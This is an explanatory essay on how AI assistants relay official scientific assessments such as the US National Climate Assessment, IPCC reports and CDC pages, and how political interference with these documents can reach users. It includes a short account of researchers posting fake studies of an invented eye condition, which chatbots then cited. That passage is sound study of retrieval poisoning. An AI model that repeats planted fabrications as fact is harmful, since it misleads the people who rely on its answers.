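# AI assistants as intermediaries for official scientific assessments under political pressure

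## Official scientific assessments and how AI assistants pass them on

An official scientific assessment is a synthesis of scientific evidence that a government or an intergovernmental body publishes in its own name. Examples include the US National Climate Assessment and the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. A health agency's web page summarising the evidence on vaccine safety also counts, though it may go through far less review than the two climate reports. Many people now learn what such documents contain from AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The assistant is then an intermediary that determines how much of the document the reader sees and in what words.

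The US Office of Management and Budget, which sets information standards for federal agencies, defines an assessment as "an evaluation of a body of scientific or technical knowledge". Under this definition, an assessment typically combines many data sources, models and assumptions, and uses professional judgment to bridge the uncertainties (quoted in Crimmins, Lamb and colleagues, 2024, *Implementation of Federal Guidelines and Best Practices for Highly Influential Scientific Assessments*).

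Sea level illustrates how an assessment differs from a dataset, a study or a policy. Decades of tide-gauge readings are a dataset. A paper that uses those readings to estimate how fast the sea is rising at one port is a study. An assessment reviews the tide-gauge and satellite data, the competing papers and the projections, and states what they jointly support and with what confidence. Whether the city should build a higher sea wall is a policy decision, which the assessment does not make. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, says that the National Climate Assessment does not direct any federal agency to act.

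A specialist can check a dataset against the instruments and a study against its methods, but checking an assessment would mean redoing the judgment of several hundred people. Most readers therefore take it on trust, in large part because of the institution that issued it. After a federal assessment of nature was discontinued, some of the researchers who had worked on it wanted to publish their findings privately. The Congressional Research Service warned in a briefing that the result "may lack the authoritativeness of a government report".

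### The US National Climate Assessment

The Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires an interagency council to send this assessment to the President and Congress at least every four years. The assessment must interpret the findings of the federal research programme and discuss their uncertainties. It must also analyse the effects of global change on agriculture, energy, water, health, biodiversity and several other areas, and project major trends for the next 25 to 100 years. The US Global Change Research Program, a partnership of about fifteen agencies under the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, produces the assessment. It has released five editions, in 2000, 2009, 2014, 2017–18 and 2023. A federal judge ruled that the long delay after the first edition violated the statute.

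The provision sets a deadline and a list of contents but does not specify who writes or reviews the text. Review requirements come from separate federal rules on information quality. These rules are strictest for "highly influential" assessments, which include the National Climate Assessment. An assessment qualifies if it could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year, or if it is novel, controversial, precedent-setting or of significant interest across agencies.

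Work on the fifth edition began in February 2020, when a Federal Steering Committee with one representative from each member agency first met. According to *Assessment Development Process* (Avery, Crimmins and colleagues, 2023), the committee determined the scope and content and approved each chapter's lead author on the recommendation of a federal coordinating author. Chapter leads then chose their own teams. They had to consider people who volunteered through a public call, but they could also choose others. More than 750 experts volunteered, about 500 of them as authors, and only three chapters had all-federal teams. Each chapter's headline findings, called Key Messages, represent the consensus of its authors and lead.

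The text then went through a series of drafts:

1. Agencies and the public commented on an annotated outline in early 2022. Authors discussed it with about 2,800 people in 34 online workshops, and some workshops led them to reconsider which topics to cover.
2. Agency experts reviewed a fuller draft.
3. In November 2022 the next draft went to the public and, at the same time, to a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, an independent body that advises the government. The academies chose the committee themselves and excluded anyone who had contributed to the assessment. Their review came out in March 2023.
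4. Authors replied in writing to the comments without seeing the names or affiliations of the members of the public who had sent them. Review editors from outside the author teams signed a statement that each team had considered every comment. The steering committee took on the academies' overarching criticisms, as the U.S. Global Change Research Program's *NCA5 Narrative Response to NASEM Review* records, and the author teams answered the line-by-line ones.
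5. Agencies reviewed the revised draft, and then conducted a final clearance review of the one after it. Publication followed on 14 November 2023.

Scientists therefore wrote the findings, and other scientists, whom officials had not picked, checked them. Officials chose the report's scope and chapter leaders, and they read the text last, after the academies had finished. Officials can also stop the work, as the Trump administration did in April 2025 when it dismissed the roughly 400 volunteers who had started on the sixth edition, according to MPR News' *White House dismisses authors of major climate report*.

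### IPCC reports and line-by-line approval

Governments have a more visible role in the IPCC. Under its rules (IPCC 2013), experts first draft a report's outline at a scoping meeting. The Panel, made up of the member governments meeting in plenary, then decides whether to prepare the report and agrees its scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The elected bureau of the relevant working group selects the authors and may include experts whom nobody nominated.

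IPCC authors write a first draft from the published literature and must identify dissenting views with significant scientific support. Experts review this draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts both review the second draft. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who cannot be among its authors. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies on its website, so anyone can trace how a passage changed during review.

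The next step depends on the part of the report. The chapters receive "acceptance", which means governments agree that they give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, without debating them line by line. The lead authors remain responsible for the content, and the cover must carry the words "but not approved in detail". The short Summary for Policymakers needs "approval". Delegates go through it line by line, in consultation with the scientists who drafted it, until the participating governments agree. A synthesis report, which combines several volumes, also has a longer text that governments adopt section by section. A fact sheet, IPCC (2024), presents the authors' presence in the room as the safeguard, because they can ensure that any change matches the underlying report and is scientifically sound.

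However, the IPCC's consistency rules work in both directions. Approval certifies that the summary agrees with the chapters, but once governments have accepted the chapters, the IPCC permits substantive changes to them only to match the summary. Wording that delegates negotiated can therefore enter the scientists' text, although the authors must list every such change in writing.

All this effort goes into a few pages because, according to Hughes (2024) in *The Politics of Approval*, the summary is the most widely read and influential part of an IPCC report, and its sentences are reused in media coverage, ministers' speeches and climate negotiations. The session that approved the synthesis of the Sixth Assessment in March 2023 ran 49 hours over schedule. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* says that the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and other large emitters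 or fuel producers weakened the message. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), whose reporters were the only media allowed in the room, found that no single delegation dominated. Both accounts can be true, since several delegations may each win a softer phrase without any of them controlling the document.

That difference in control seems to matter more than the amount of official involvement. Governments review every line of an IPCC summary, but one that wants a change has to persuade the others in front of the scientists and an outside observer. In the American process, officials leave the headline findings to the report's authors, but a single administration controls the steering committee, the final clearance and the website.

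### From a question to an answer

Suppose a homeowner in Norfolk, Virginia, asks an assistant how fast the sea is rising there. The Fifth National Climate Assessment covers this topic, and it can influence the answer at four points, two of them months before the homeowner asks.

*Training text* is the very large body of writing from which a model first learns to predict words. The assessment probably appears in it many times, because its authors gave up their rights in the text so that anyone could copy it, and because newspapers, planners and bloggers have quoted it. The model does not keep a labelled copy, but it tends to produce certain statements that mix the official wording with everything else on the subject. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?*, a Washington Post article from April 2026, explains that this mixture includes medical journals, hospital websites, social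 media and question-and-answer forums.

In *post-training*, which follows this first large pass, developers teach a model how to behave. If the people who write or grade example answers treat an agency's guidance as correct, the model learns to give that guidance and perhaps to favour the agency in general. Meta has announced that it worked with more than 1,000 physicians to curate training data on health, and OpenAI has worked with more than 250 to improve its model's responses. These physicians' views of what is authoritative therefore shape the models' answers.

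The *system prompt* contains standing instructions that a developer or deployer gives a model before the user writes anything. A company that runs a property-insurance site might paste a passage of the assessment into the prompt or instruct the model to prefer government sources on flood risk, and the homeowner ordinarily wouldn't see either one.

*Retrieval* means fetching documents when a user asks a question and giving them to the model to use in its answer. The assistant turns the homeowner's question into a search, picks some of the results, and writes a reply using passages from them and what it learned in training. This is the entry point a user is most likely to notice, since the assistant can link to the pages it used.

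The four reflect a change in the document at very different speeds. A model trained in 2024 continues to reflect the assessment as it stood then, even if the original is later changed. Retrieval picks up an edit as soon as the search tool finds the new page. The fifth edition is unusually exposed to edits reaching users through retrieval, because it was the first whose official version was the website rather than a printed volume. After an edit, the same assistant may have the old finding in its training and the new one in its search results. Its post-training and system prompt then largely determine which one the homeowner hears.

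AI assistants can also pass on claims from fabricated documents. In 2024 researchers invented an eye condition called "bixonimania" and posted fake studies of it online, which included a nonexistent university and a line admitting that the entire paper was made up. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, chatbots were citing the condition within weeks. Developers seldom retrain a model that fast, so the chatbots more likely retrieved the studies than learned of them in training. If chatbots accept a fake this crude, they would have much less reason to suspect a real agency page with a few altered sentences.

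### How many people ask

Usage data are much better for health than for climate or other sciences. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people worldwide use ChatGPT for health information every day, and that over 5% of all messages concern health care, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026) relays a later estimate that Americans sent more than 40 million health messages a week on someone else's behalf in October 2026.

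Those numbers come from a company with a product to promote, but independent surveys also find heavy use. A May 2026 poll by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of US adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. A month later, the Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) found that 34% of adults say they use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis. Only 5% of these users call the information unhelpful.

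Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that about 65,000 American adults had shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the most common main subject, at one conversation in ten. Participants opted in, so these proportions may not hold for the whole country. The study also looked at whether users check what they are told, but only in conversations about politics. Users asked for evidence in just 0.22% of those conversations and cited a source from elsewhere in 0.36%.

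Government health agencies still had a larger direct audience than chatbots in October 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* reports that 45% of adults told Pew that month that they get health information from these agencies at least sometimes, while 22% named chatbots. The two audiences overlap, though, because a chatbot's answer may draw on an agency's page.

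Deference means giving a claim weight because of who made it, in addition to any visible evidence for it. An assistant that defers to official assessments will usually serve its users well, because several hundred specialists and their reviewers have weighed more evidence than any user could. But the assistant is relying on the agency's name, which stays on an assessment even when officials change its findings, wording or availability for political reasons and outside the scientific process. The assistant then passes those changes on to millions of people with the agency's authority. An assistant that does not defer needs another way to decide which official statements to believe, and its developer provides one. A private company then makes the final judgment about what the science shows, without the public comment or academy review that the assessment went through.

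## Political interference and legitimate revision

Official assessments change often, and most of the changes improve them. Political interference is a change to an assessment's findings, wording or availability that someone makes both for political reasons and outside the document's scientific process. A correction that the authors make because of the evidence is not interference, even if it pleases a minister. A web editor who skips review through carelessness has made a mistake, but has not interfered politically.

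Several kinds of legitimate change can look like interference to an outsider:

- *Correcting an error.* In 2010 the IPCC disowned a statement in its 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, because the claim had no sound source.
- *New evidence.* A later edition may raise its projection of sea-level rise because satellites have since measured faster melting of the ice sheets.
- *A lawful policy choice.* An administration can accept an assessment and still decline to act on it.
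- *Ordinary editing.* A copy editor may shorten a sentence without altering what a careful reader would conclude from it.

People seldom write down their motives, so it is easier to start with the evidence in documents. The most useful questions are who made the change, whether the authors agreed to it, whether anyone published the reasons and evidence for it, and whether it went through the same review as the rest of the text. No single answer is decisive, because an official can spot a real mistake and authors can consent under pressure. The answers matter more when the altered sentence states a finding than when it recommends an action, because officials have a proper say in recommendations.

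In the United States, accusations of political interference nearly always come from the party that doesn't hold the White House. It therefore helps to apply the questions to older accusations against both parties before applying them to the CDC's rewritten autism page or the Energy Department's 2025 climate report.

### White House edits to climate reports

Philip Cooney, a lawyer, became chief of staff of the White House Council on Environmental Quality in 2001. He had previously led the climate team at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association. *Political Interference with Climate Change Science under the Bush Administration* (2007), a report by the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, examined four rounds of White House edits to a 2003 strategic plan for federal climate research. It counted at least 294 changes by Cooney and his colleague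 Bryan Hannegan. The committee's Democratic majority classed 181 as exaggerating or stressing uncertainty and 113 as playing down the human role in warming.

Most of the edits were small. Cooney changed a statement that warming "will" affect Arctic land areas to say that it "may". The draft said models had "demonstrated" that the past century's changes were consistent with a significant human contribution, and he replaced "demonstrated" with "indicated" and added "likely". CEQ also changed "severe" impacts to "significant (positive or negative)" ones. The plan set out a research programme and was not an assessment, but it described the state of the science. CEQ removed nine references to the first National Climate Assessment from drafts of the plan.

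The committee's Republicans replied in *Preliminary Minority Views on Draft Committee Report* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2007) that the edits were ordinary comments in a review involving nearly thirty agencies. James Mahoney, a meteorologist who directed the climate programme, had stated in a letter that he held final authority over its reports and that he had modified or rejected some of the proposed edits. The Republicans added that Hannegan was a climate scientist and that the majority had not formally asked outside experts about the individual edits. The committee approved the majority's report on a party-line vote (American Institute of Physics, 2007).

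The figure of 294 needs some care because it counts changes across successive drafts, and only "dozens" of those changes reached the final plan. It also depends on how congressional investigators classified the changes. However, a memorandum that Mahoney and a colleague sent Cooney in November 2002 about another climate report, *Our Changing Planet*, weakens the argument from Mahoney's authority. They had accepted about 80% of CEQ's roughly 110 revisions but objected to others. Cooney had written that better models could provide information on ecosystems "in the long run", and they answered that research was already providing it. They also warned that one of his deletions would make the summary "less accurate and less balanced". Both changes are in the published version.

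Cooney testified that his scientific comments followed a 2001 report by the National Academy of Sciences. Yet in a draft of the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Report on the Environment*, he crossed out a quotation from that report saying that greenhouse gases were accumulating because of human activities. He put in a vaguer sentence about activities that "may affect" the balance of radiation. He also added a reference to a paper, partly funded by his former employer, that disputed the academy's view of past temperatures. He wrote in a memo to the Vice President's office that the paper could "invigorate debate."

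Cooney's cover note on the EPA edits read "These changes must be made", and the White House budget office told the agency that no further changes were possible. EPA staff then wrote a paper giving the agency's head, Christine Todd Whitman, three options: accept the edits and take the blame for "poorly representing the science", drop the climate section, or keep fighting. The staff thought only the third could produce a credible text, but that it would probably fail. Whitman dropped the section, and the draft came out in June 2003 with no discussion of climate change. Washington Monthly's *The Postmodern White House* (2003) reproduced part of the staff paper within months of its writing.

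The minority stressed that the decision was Whitman's. CEQ's chairman, James Connaughton, testified that he would have been content to let the scientists reconcile the comments, and that Whitman proposed referring readers to a fuller document instead. Cooney denied that his note was an order. But officials outside the agency had created the choices she faced, which the staff's paper describes, and consent given under those conditions should count for little. The omission also left critics no false sentence to point to, an advantage the EPA's staff had listed.

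One deletion in the period was less clear. Cooney asked why an EPA report on air quality mentioned climate, and the agency agreed to leave the subject out on the grounds that the report dealt with other pollutants and the government covered greenhouse gases elsewhere. Officials may legitimately set a report's scope, but their claim was weaker here because scientists had already drafted the climate section and the 2000 edition had included one.

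### Hurricane Dorian and the CDC's pandemic reports

The clearest finding against political appointees concerns the forecast for Hurricane Dorian. On 1 September 2019 President Trump said the hurricane would probably hit Alabama and other states hard. Within minutes the National Weather Service office in Birmingham announced that Alabama would see no impact. Five days later its parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), said in an unsigned statement that the Birmingham message was "inconsistent with probabilities from the best forecast products available" (quoted in Lincoln Daily News, *U.S. agency violated science policy by backing Trump hurricane tweet, report finds*). The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NOAA's September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts* (2020) traces the statement to a request from the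 acting White House chief of staff.

The statement had some basis, since some earlier maps gave a corner of Alabama a small chance of tropical-storm winds. But NOAA's integrity policy applied to procedure as well as content. After four complaints, the agency hired the National Academy of Public Administration to investigate, and Volz (2020) accepted its conclusions in *Final Decision on Allegations of Scientific Misconduct*. NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, and its communications director, Julie Roberts, had violated the policy by not consulting the Birmingham forecasters and by yielding to outside pressure to issue a statement criticising them. Volz dismissed a further allegation that NOAA's leaders had improperly limited forecasters' contact with the press, because the agency routinely centralised media calls during storms.

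Jacobs and Roberts had not wanted to issue anything. They twice recommended removing the reference to Birmingham, but when it stayed in, they released the text anyway. Volz could not judge the Commerce Department officials who helped draft the text, because NOAA's policy applied only to NOAA personnel. The panel could not interview several of the people most involved. Jacobs denied violating the policy, and the American Institute of Physics noted that nobody had recommended punishing him. The Senate confirmed him as NOAA's administrator in October 2025.

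The COVID-19 pandemic was a more mixed case. In October 2022 the Democratic-led Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis reported that appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services had tried to alter, rebut or delay at least 19 scientific reports from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2020, and had succeeded in altering or delaying at least five. Most of the reports were for the CDC's journal, the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*. After pressure from the department, the CDC added the word "Limited" to the title of a paper on the early spread of the virus in the United States. It also delayed by a day a clinical alert about a dangerous inflammatory syndrome in children.

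The emails show the motive unusually clearly. Paul Alexander, an adviser in the department's communications office, called CDC papers "hit pieces on the administration" and demanded that nothing appear until he had read it and agreed with it. The CDC did not give him that power, but the journal's editor-in-chief, Charlotte Kent, told him that references to schools had been removed from a paper on an outbreak at a Georgia summer camp in response to comments from him and the CDC's leaders.

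In *Select Subcommittee Witness Confirms No Politicization of CDC Scientific Publications* (2020), Republicans on the House Oversight Committee drew the opposite conclusion from Kent's testimony. Kent had testified that she protected the journal's scientific integrity, that the CDC director's edits to the Georgia paper did not change its science, and that nobody outside the agency had delayed a paper. Her testimony is good evidence that the data and results were left intact, but weaker evidence that titles and opening sentences were, and many readers never get past those. It is also hard to tell who caused the delays. A paper on the surge in hydroxychloroquine prescriptions came out on 4 September instead of 30 June, after appointees had discussed "shelving" it, but the subcommittee's account does not establish that they caused the whole delay.

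CDC guidance was easier to influence than the journal. Robert Redfield, then the agency's director, agreed that officials had "compromised" guidance documents on several occasions, and said that guidance usually needed the White House budget office's approval. Some of that control is legitimate, because writing guidance for restaurants or churches involves weighing the risk of infection against other interests. But readers could not tell which sentences came from epidemiologists and which from the budget office.

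### Two cases from the Biden years

On 1 February 2021 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union that had endorsed Joe Biden, sent the CDC and White House staff a paragraph for the agency's forthcoming guidance on reopening schools. The union proposed that employers offer telework or reassignment to staff who were at high risk from COVID-19 or lived with someone who was. Two days later the CDC's new director, Rochelle Walensky, replied that the language was "being worked into (with just a few small tweaks)" the guidance, along with an executive summary the union had suggested. On 11 February, the day before the CDC published the guidance, the union asked for "clear closure triggers" and a line stating that a new variant might require an update. The emails appear in *AFT Follow-up* (Trautner, 2021), which the conservative group Judicial Watch obtained under the Freedom of Information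 Act.

Education Week (2021) reported that Richard Burr, a Republican senator, complained of "preferred access". In March 2022 House Republicans went further in the House Oversight Committee's *Investigation Reveals Biden's CDC Bypassed Scientific Norms* (2022), charging that the CDC had granted the request for a closure trigger and so kept thousands of schools shut. They also cited Henry Walke, a career CDC scientist, who called this level of coordination with an outside group "uncommon".

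Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, called it "normal rulemaking", according to Fox News. The union maintained in its rebuttal, *The Select Subcommittee's Revisionist History of School Closures During the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2024), that the CDC had consulted about 50 organisations, some of which saw the draft before the union did. By the union's account, the CDC accepted the passage on high-risk staff and the line on variants but refused the triggers.

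The emails support the union's case on the content of the guidance, but its critics have the better case on the process. The leaked paragraph that the union quoted on 11 February already tied the recommended mode of teaching to the level of community transmission, so that link cannot have come from the union's request that day. The wording on high-risk staff is employment advice, and the line on variants does not state a finding. But an interested party supplied text that was used almost verbatim, the CDC's director handled the request personally, and the guidance did not cite the source of the wording. This was undisclosed lobbying over policy advice, but unlike Cooney's edits, it did not replace scientists' conclusions.

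The second, worse case involves the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH). It is a private body, so its Standards of Care are not an official assessment, but clinicians and courts treat them as authoritative. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Biden officials pushed to remove age limits for trans surgery, documents show* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, says a draft from late 2021 set minimum ages of 14 for hormone treatment, 15 for mastectomy, 16 for breast augmentation or facial surgery, and 17 for genital surgery or hysterectomy. The final version, from September 2022, had no such minimums.

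Internal emails disclosed in a lawsuit over Alabama's law on such treatment describe a meeting with the staff of Rachel Levine, then assistant secretary for health. Levine feared that specific ages would lead to "devastating legislation for trans care" (quoted in The Free Press) and wondered whether WPATH could remove them. The Daily Wire reported that one member replied with surprise at the request after the experts' "endless discussions" to reach a consensus. Singal noted in *Unsealed Court Documents Show That Admiral Rachel Levine Pressured WPATH* that WPATH first labelled the removal a "correction" and later withdrew the correction notice.

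Cantor (2024), an expert report filed in the case, went further and accused WPATH of inventing its public explanation. That is a claim by one side in litigation, and the emails record Levine's views second-hand. Brock (2024), writing for a conservative outlet, reported that the American Academy of Pediatrics had also pushed for the removal after four specialists reviewed the text. Still, the stated concern from Levine's office was about legislatures, it arrived after the experts had settled on ages, and no new evidence accompanied the change. The same features made the climate edits objectionable. The main difference is that Levine could only ask for the change, so WPATH shares responsibility for agreeing to it.

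### The 1995 dispute over IPCC chapter 8

Authors sometimes make suspicious-looking changes to their own reports. Chapter 8 of the IPCC's second assessment examined whether humans had caused the observed warming. In Madrid in November 1995, delegates accepted the underlying chapters and approved a summary with the conclusion that the balance of evidence "suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". Benjamin Santer, the convening lead author of Chapter 8, then revised the chapter. He removed several passages that stressed how far scientists were from attributing the warming to greenhouse gases, as well as a concluding summary that other chapters did not have.

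Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, criticized the changes in a June 1996 *Wall Street Journal* article. He called them a "disturbing corruption of the peer-review process" and argued that they had misled the public about what the reviewers had seen. Critics could also point to a letter in which the US State Department had asked the IPCC, before the Madrid meeting, to keep the chapters open and have authors modify them in light of the discussion there.

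Santer and his fellow lead authors answered that he had been responding to comments from reviewers and governments, as IPCC practice required, and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. The IPCC's leaders supported him. The revision passes on who made the change and whether the authors agreed. It does much less well on publication and review, because the IPCC published no list of the changes and the final wording came after the last formal review. The rules at the time did not clearly allow or forbid that.

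The charge of political tampering seems to fail because the scientist responsible for the words chose them himself and could defend each one on the evidence. Later assessments found stronger evidence of human influence, but that does not show that the changes were made properly. The charge of poor record-keeping was fair. The IPCC added review editors to its procedures in 1999, and authors must now list such changes.

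Outsiders rarely learn in time to ask such questions. Cooney edited the climate plan in 2002 and 2003, but the *New York Times* obtained the marked-up drafts only in 2005. The emails about WPATH's age limits came out through a lawsuit nearly two years after publication. Dorian was the exception, because forecasters had publicly contradicted the President. Until such records become public, an AI assistant has none of the evidence needed to judge these cases.

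### Scientific-integrity rules from Obama to Trump

When Cooney was editing, federal policy on research misconduct covered fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. No government-wide integrity policy dealt with an official who rewrote a finding. In a March 2009 memorandum, President Obama told political officials not to suppress or alter scientific findings. In December 2010, his science adviser, John Holdren, told agencies to write their own policies and barred press officers from directing scientists to change results. NOAA's policy covers political appointees as well as career staff, and it gives scientists a say over official communications that rely on their work.

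The first Trump administration left these policies in place, and under them NOAA ruled against its own acting head. Volz recommended that the Commerce Department adopt a policy for its own leadership and set up a way to investigate senior political officials. President Biden's memorandum of January 2021 and the White House framework of 2023 were meant to close such gaps. The framework gave agencies a common definition of interference, which included suppressing or distorting findings and intervening in clearance without scientific justification. It also called for a designated integrity official at each agency. But all of this rested on presidential authority, so a later president could undo it.

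President Trump issued an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, on 23 May 2025. It returned agencies to the scientific integrity policies in force on 19 January 2021, the last full day of the first Trump administration, until they wrote new ones. The order defines gold standard science as reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, collaborative, sceptical of its own assumptions, falsifiable, subject to unbiased peer review, accepting of negative results and free of conflicts of interest. It also tells agencies to protect dissenting scientific views. It cites the CDC's school guidance, which included edits from a teachers' union, as one example of what had gone wrong.

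Few scientists would object to the list itself, much of which comes from researchers' own campaigns for replication and open data, but critics objected to who would apply it. The order makes a senior appointee chosen by the agency head responsible for handling alleged violations, correcting scientific information and referring staff for discipline. Thousands of people signed an open letter, organised by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science, warning that appointees could use these powers to discredit findings they disliked. Some of the properties also fit certain fields badly, because epidemics cannot be repeated and long-term health studies often depend on records that researchers must keep confidential.

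The order is strongest on publishing reasons and evidence. If agencies follow it, outsiders will see more of the data and models behind official claims. It does much less about who may change a finding, and its demand for openness about uncertainty could help someone in Cooney's position, who might present each added "may" as compliance. Enforcement is the larger weakness. Under the order, a complaint like the one about Dorian would go to an appointee picked by the agency's head. In 2019 that head would have been either Jacobs or the Commerce Secretary, whose office had received the White House's request.

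## Assessments removed, rewritten and replaced since 2025

In 2025 the US government took the National Climate Assessments offline, reversed the CDC's position on vaccines and autism without changing the page's address, and published a climate report that contradicted the assessments it had just removed. Each case causes a different problem for an AI assistant. If a document is gone, a search may find only other people's accounts of it. If the text of a page is replaced but its address stays the same, the page looks as trustworthy as it did before. If a government issues a rival document, the assistant has two official sources that disagree and no obvious rule for choosing between them.

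### The National Climate Assessments go offline

On Monday 30 June 2025, the website of the U.S. Global Change Research Program went offline, along with the assessments it hosted. An archived copy shows that the site was still working the day before, according to Scientific American's *Top Website for Crucial U.S. Climate Information Goes Dark*. In the Associated Press report *Major climate change reports are removed from U.S. websites*, Borenstein (2025) found no notice explaining the removal and no link to another copy.

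The White House told Borenstein that NASA would house the assessments to comply with the law. Borenstein could not find them on NASA's websites, and the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *National Climate Assessments Removed from Federal Websites* (2025) recorded no further explanation. Energy Secretary Chris Wright later gave a different explanation, telling CNN that the old editions were offline "because we're reviewing them" and that the administration would publish updated versions with comments (quoted in GPS Daily, *US to rewrite its past national climate reports*).

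An agency can keep a report available while reviewing it, for example by putting a notice at the top. The people who could have carried out a normal review had also left by then. The administration had dismissed the sixth edition's authors in April, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it had reportedly cancelled the programme's support contract and dismissed or reassigned its federal staff. Nobody altered a finding, so the interference affected only availability.

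Very little of the text was lost. Borenstein found past editions in NOAA's library, and the Internet Archive, a non-profit that saves copies of web pages, had captured the original site. Climate.us, a non-governmental successor to NOAA's Climate.gov, put up a clone of the fifth edition, according to its *Climate experts respond to the government's plan* (2026). *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* (Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila, 2026) linked to a PDF of the full report on a federal website, the Climate Resilience Toolkit, more than a year after the main site went down.

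The removal did break every link to the report's official address that newspapers, planners and researchers had made over the years. The fifth edition also had an interactive atlas of projections by county, which a PDF cannot reproduce. An assistant might still find the right passage for the homeowner in Norfolk in the clone. But if its developer has told it to prefer government websites, a rule that normally improves its answers, it may skip the clone and give a worse answer based on whatever the government still displays prominently.

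The sixth edition has two possible successors. *The administration has a new climate change office* (Waldman, July 2026) reported that the White House had reconstituted the research programme under Matthew Wielicki, a former University of Alabama geochemist who often attacks climate science on social media. Wielicki had been asking on X what the next assessment should include. He had called climate change an "imaginary problem" in a recent post, according to Eos' *A Climate Skeptic Will Oversee the National Climate Assessment*.

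Some of the dismissed authors carried on outside the government. They published a first paper in October 2026 as part of an effort to publish research that would have informed the assessment, according to SEJ's *After Trump Scraps Key Climate Report, Scientists Plow Ahead Anyway* (2026). One of its lead authors was Costa Samaras, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. The law still requires an official edition, which the programme had planned to publish by 2028. An assistant may therefore have to deal with both an official sixth assessment by people most climate scientists distrust and unofficial work by the people the government originally chose.

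### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Until 19 November 2025, the CDC told parents on its autism and vaccines page that studies had shown "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder", and that researchers had found no links with any vaccine ingredient. A new version posted that evening called the denial of a link "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that research had not excluded a causal role for the vaccines given to infants. It also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link. CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* quotes both versions and reports that the CDC also removed scientific reviews of vaccines from its website.

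The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", is still correct. It stayed on the page with an asterisk, above text that contradicts it. According to a footnote quoted by Newser, the heading "has not been removed due to an agreement with" the chair of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy. Cassidy is a Republican physician whose support had been critical to confirming Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary. Kennedy had promised him that such statements would stay on the website.

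It became clear within days who had ordered the change to the CDC's web page, which is usually hard to establish. CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines* reported that, according to CDC officials, political appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services had devised the new text and told an employee in the acting CDC director's office to post it. Previously the agency had changed the page only after consulting specialists at two of its centres. Kennedy then told the *New York Times* that he had personally ordered the change. Debra Houry, who had resigned as the CDC's chief medical officer in August, said that the agency's scientists had no part in it. She was not a direct witness, but her account agrees with that of the officials who were still there.

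The department's spokesman, Andrew Nixon, called the new text a "common-sense update" in keeping with "gold standard science". He argued that studies "have not definitively ruled out potential associations" and that agencies had dismissed research suggesting possible biological mechanisms.

The first argument is partly right, because no study can prove that an effect is exactly zero. A study can only show that any effect is smaller than a certain size, and that limit shrinks as researchers follow more children. But the American Academy of Pediatrics counts more than 40 high-quality studies in seven countries, covering over 5.6 million people. If that isn't enough to support a negative statement, no agency could ever state that anything is safe. The old wording was also more careful than the department implied, since "no links have been found" describes the results of the research and is still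 true. A plausible mechanism for harm is a reason to study whether the harm occurs, which researchers have already done.

The change therefore counts as interference on all the earlier questions. A politician ordered it, the specialists had no say, no new study prompted it, and no one has described any review of it. It also altered a finding rather than a recommendation.

The page is now an especially awkward source for an assistant because its heading and first paragraph nearly contradict each other. Software that relies on the heading would report that the CDC considers vaccines safe with respect to autism, while software that extracts the first paragraph would report nearly the opposite. Both answers would link to the same page, and a user who checked it would find support for either. CBS News also found that other federal health pages about autism and vaccines had not changed by the following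 afternoon, so for a while the answer also depended on which page the search ranked first.

People were no better at working out the agency's position. In a survey after the change, half of respondents said they did not know which message was on the CDC's site, and only 20% picked the new wording (Medical Economics, 2025). Patrick Jamieson of the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which ran the survey, thought the leftover heading might be partly responsible.

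### What the new wording does to readers

Robert Böhm, a social psychologist at the University of Vienna, and his colleagues tested both versions of the text on 2,989 American adults. They published the results in *Science* on 30 April 2026 as *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines*. One group read the old statement that there is no link, another read the new one, including the line about ignored studies, and a control group read neither. All three groups then used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with statements about vaccines, science and the government.

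CIDRAP News' *Words matter* reports that people who read the new text judged vaccines to be riskier, were less inclined to get recommended vaccinations, trusted the CDC less and were more prone to conspiratorial reasoning. The effects were similar whatever the participants' politics, which is a little surprising because the two parties seem to start from different views. In the Annenberg survey, nearly three-quarters of Democrats chose the "no link" statement, but only a third of Republicans did.

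Neither the paper's abstract nor CIDRAP News gives the size of these effects, and a sample of nearly 3,000 can reveal shifts too small to change many decisions. The participants also stated their intentions in a survey, and some may forget the text before their next doctor's appointment.

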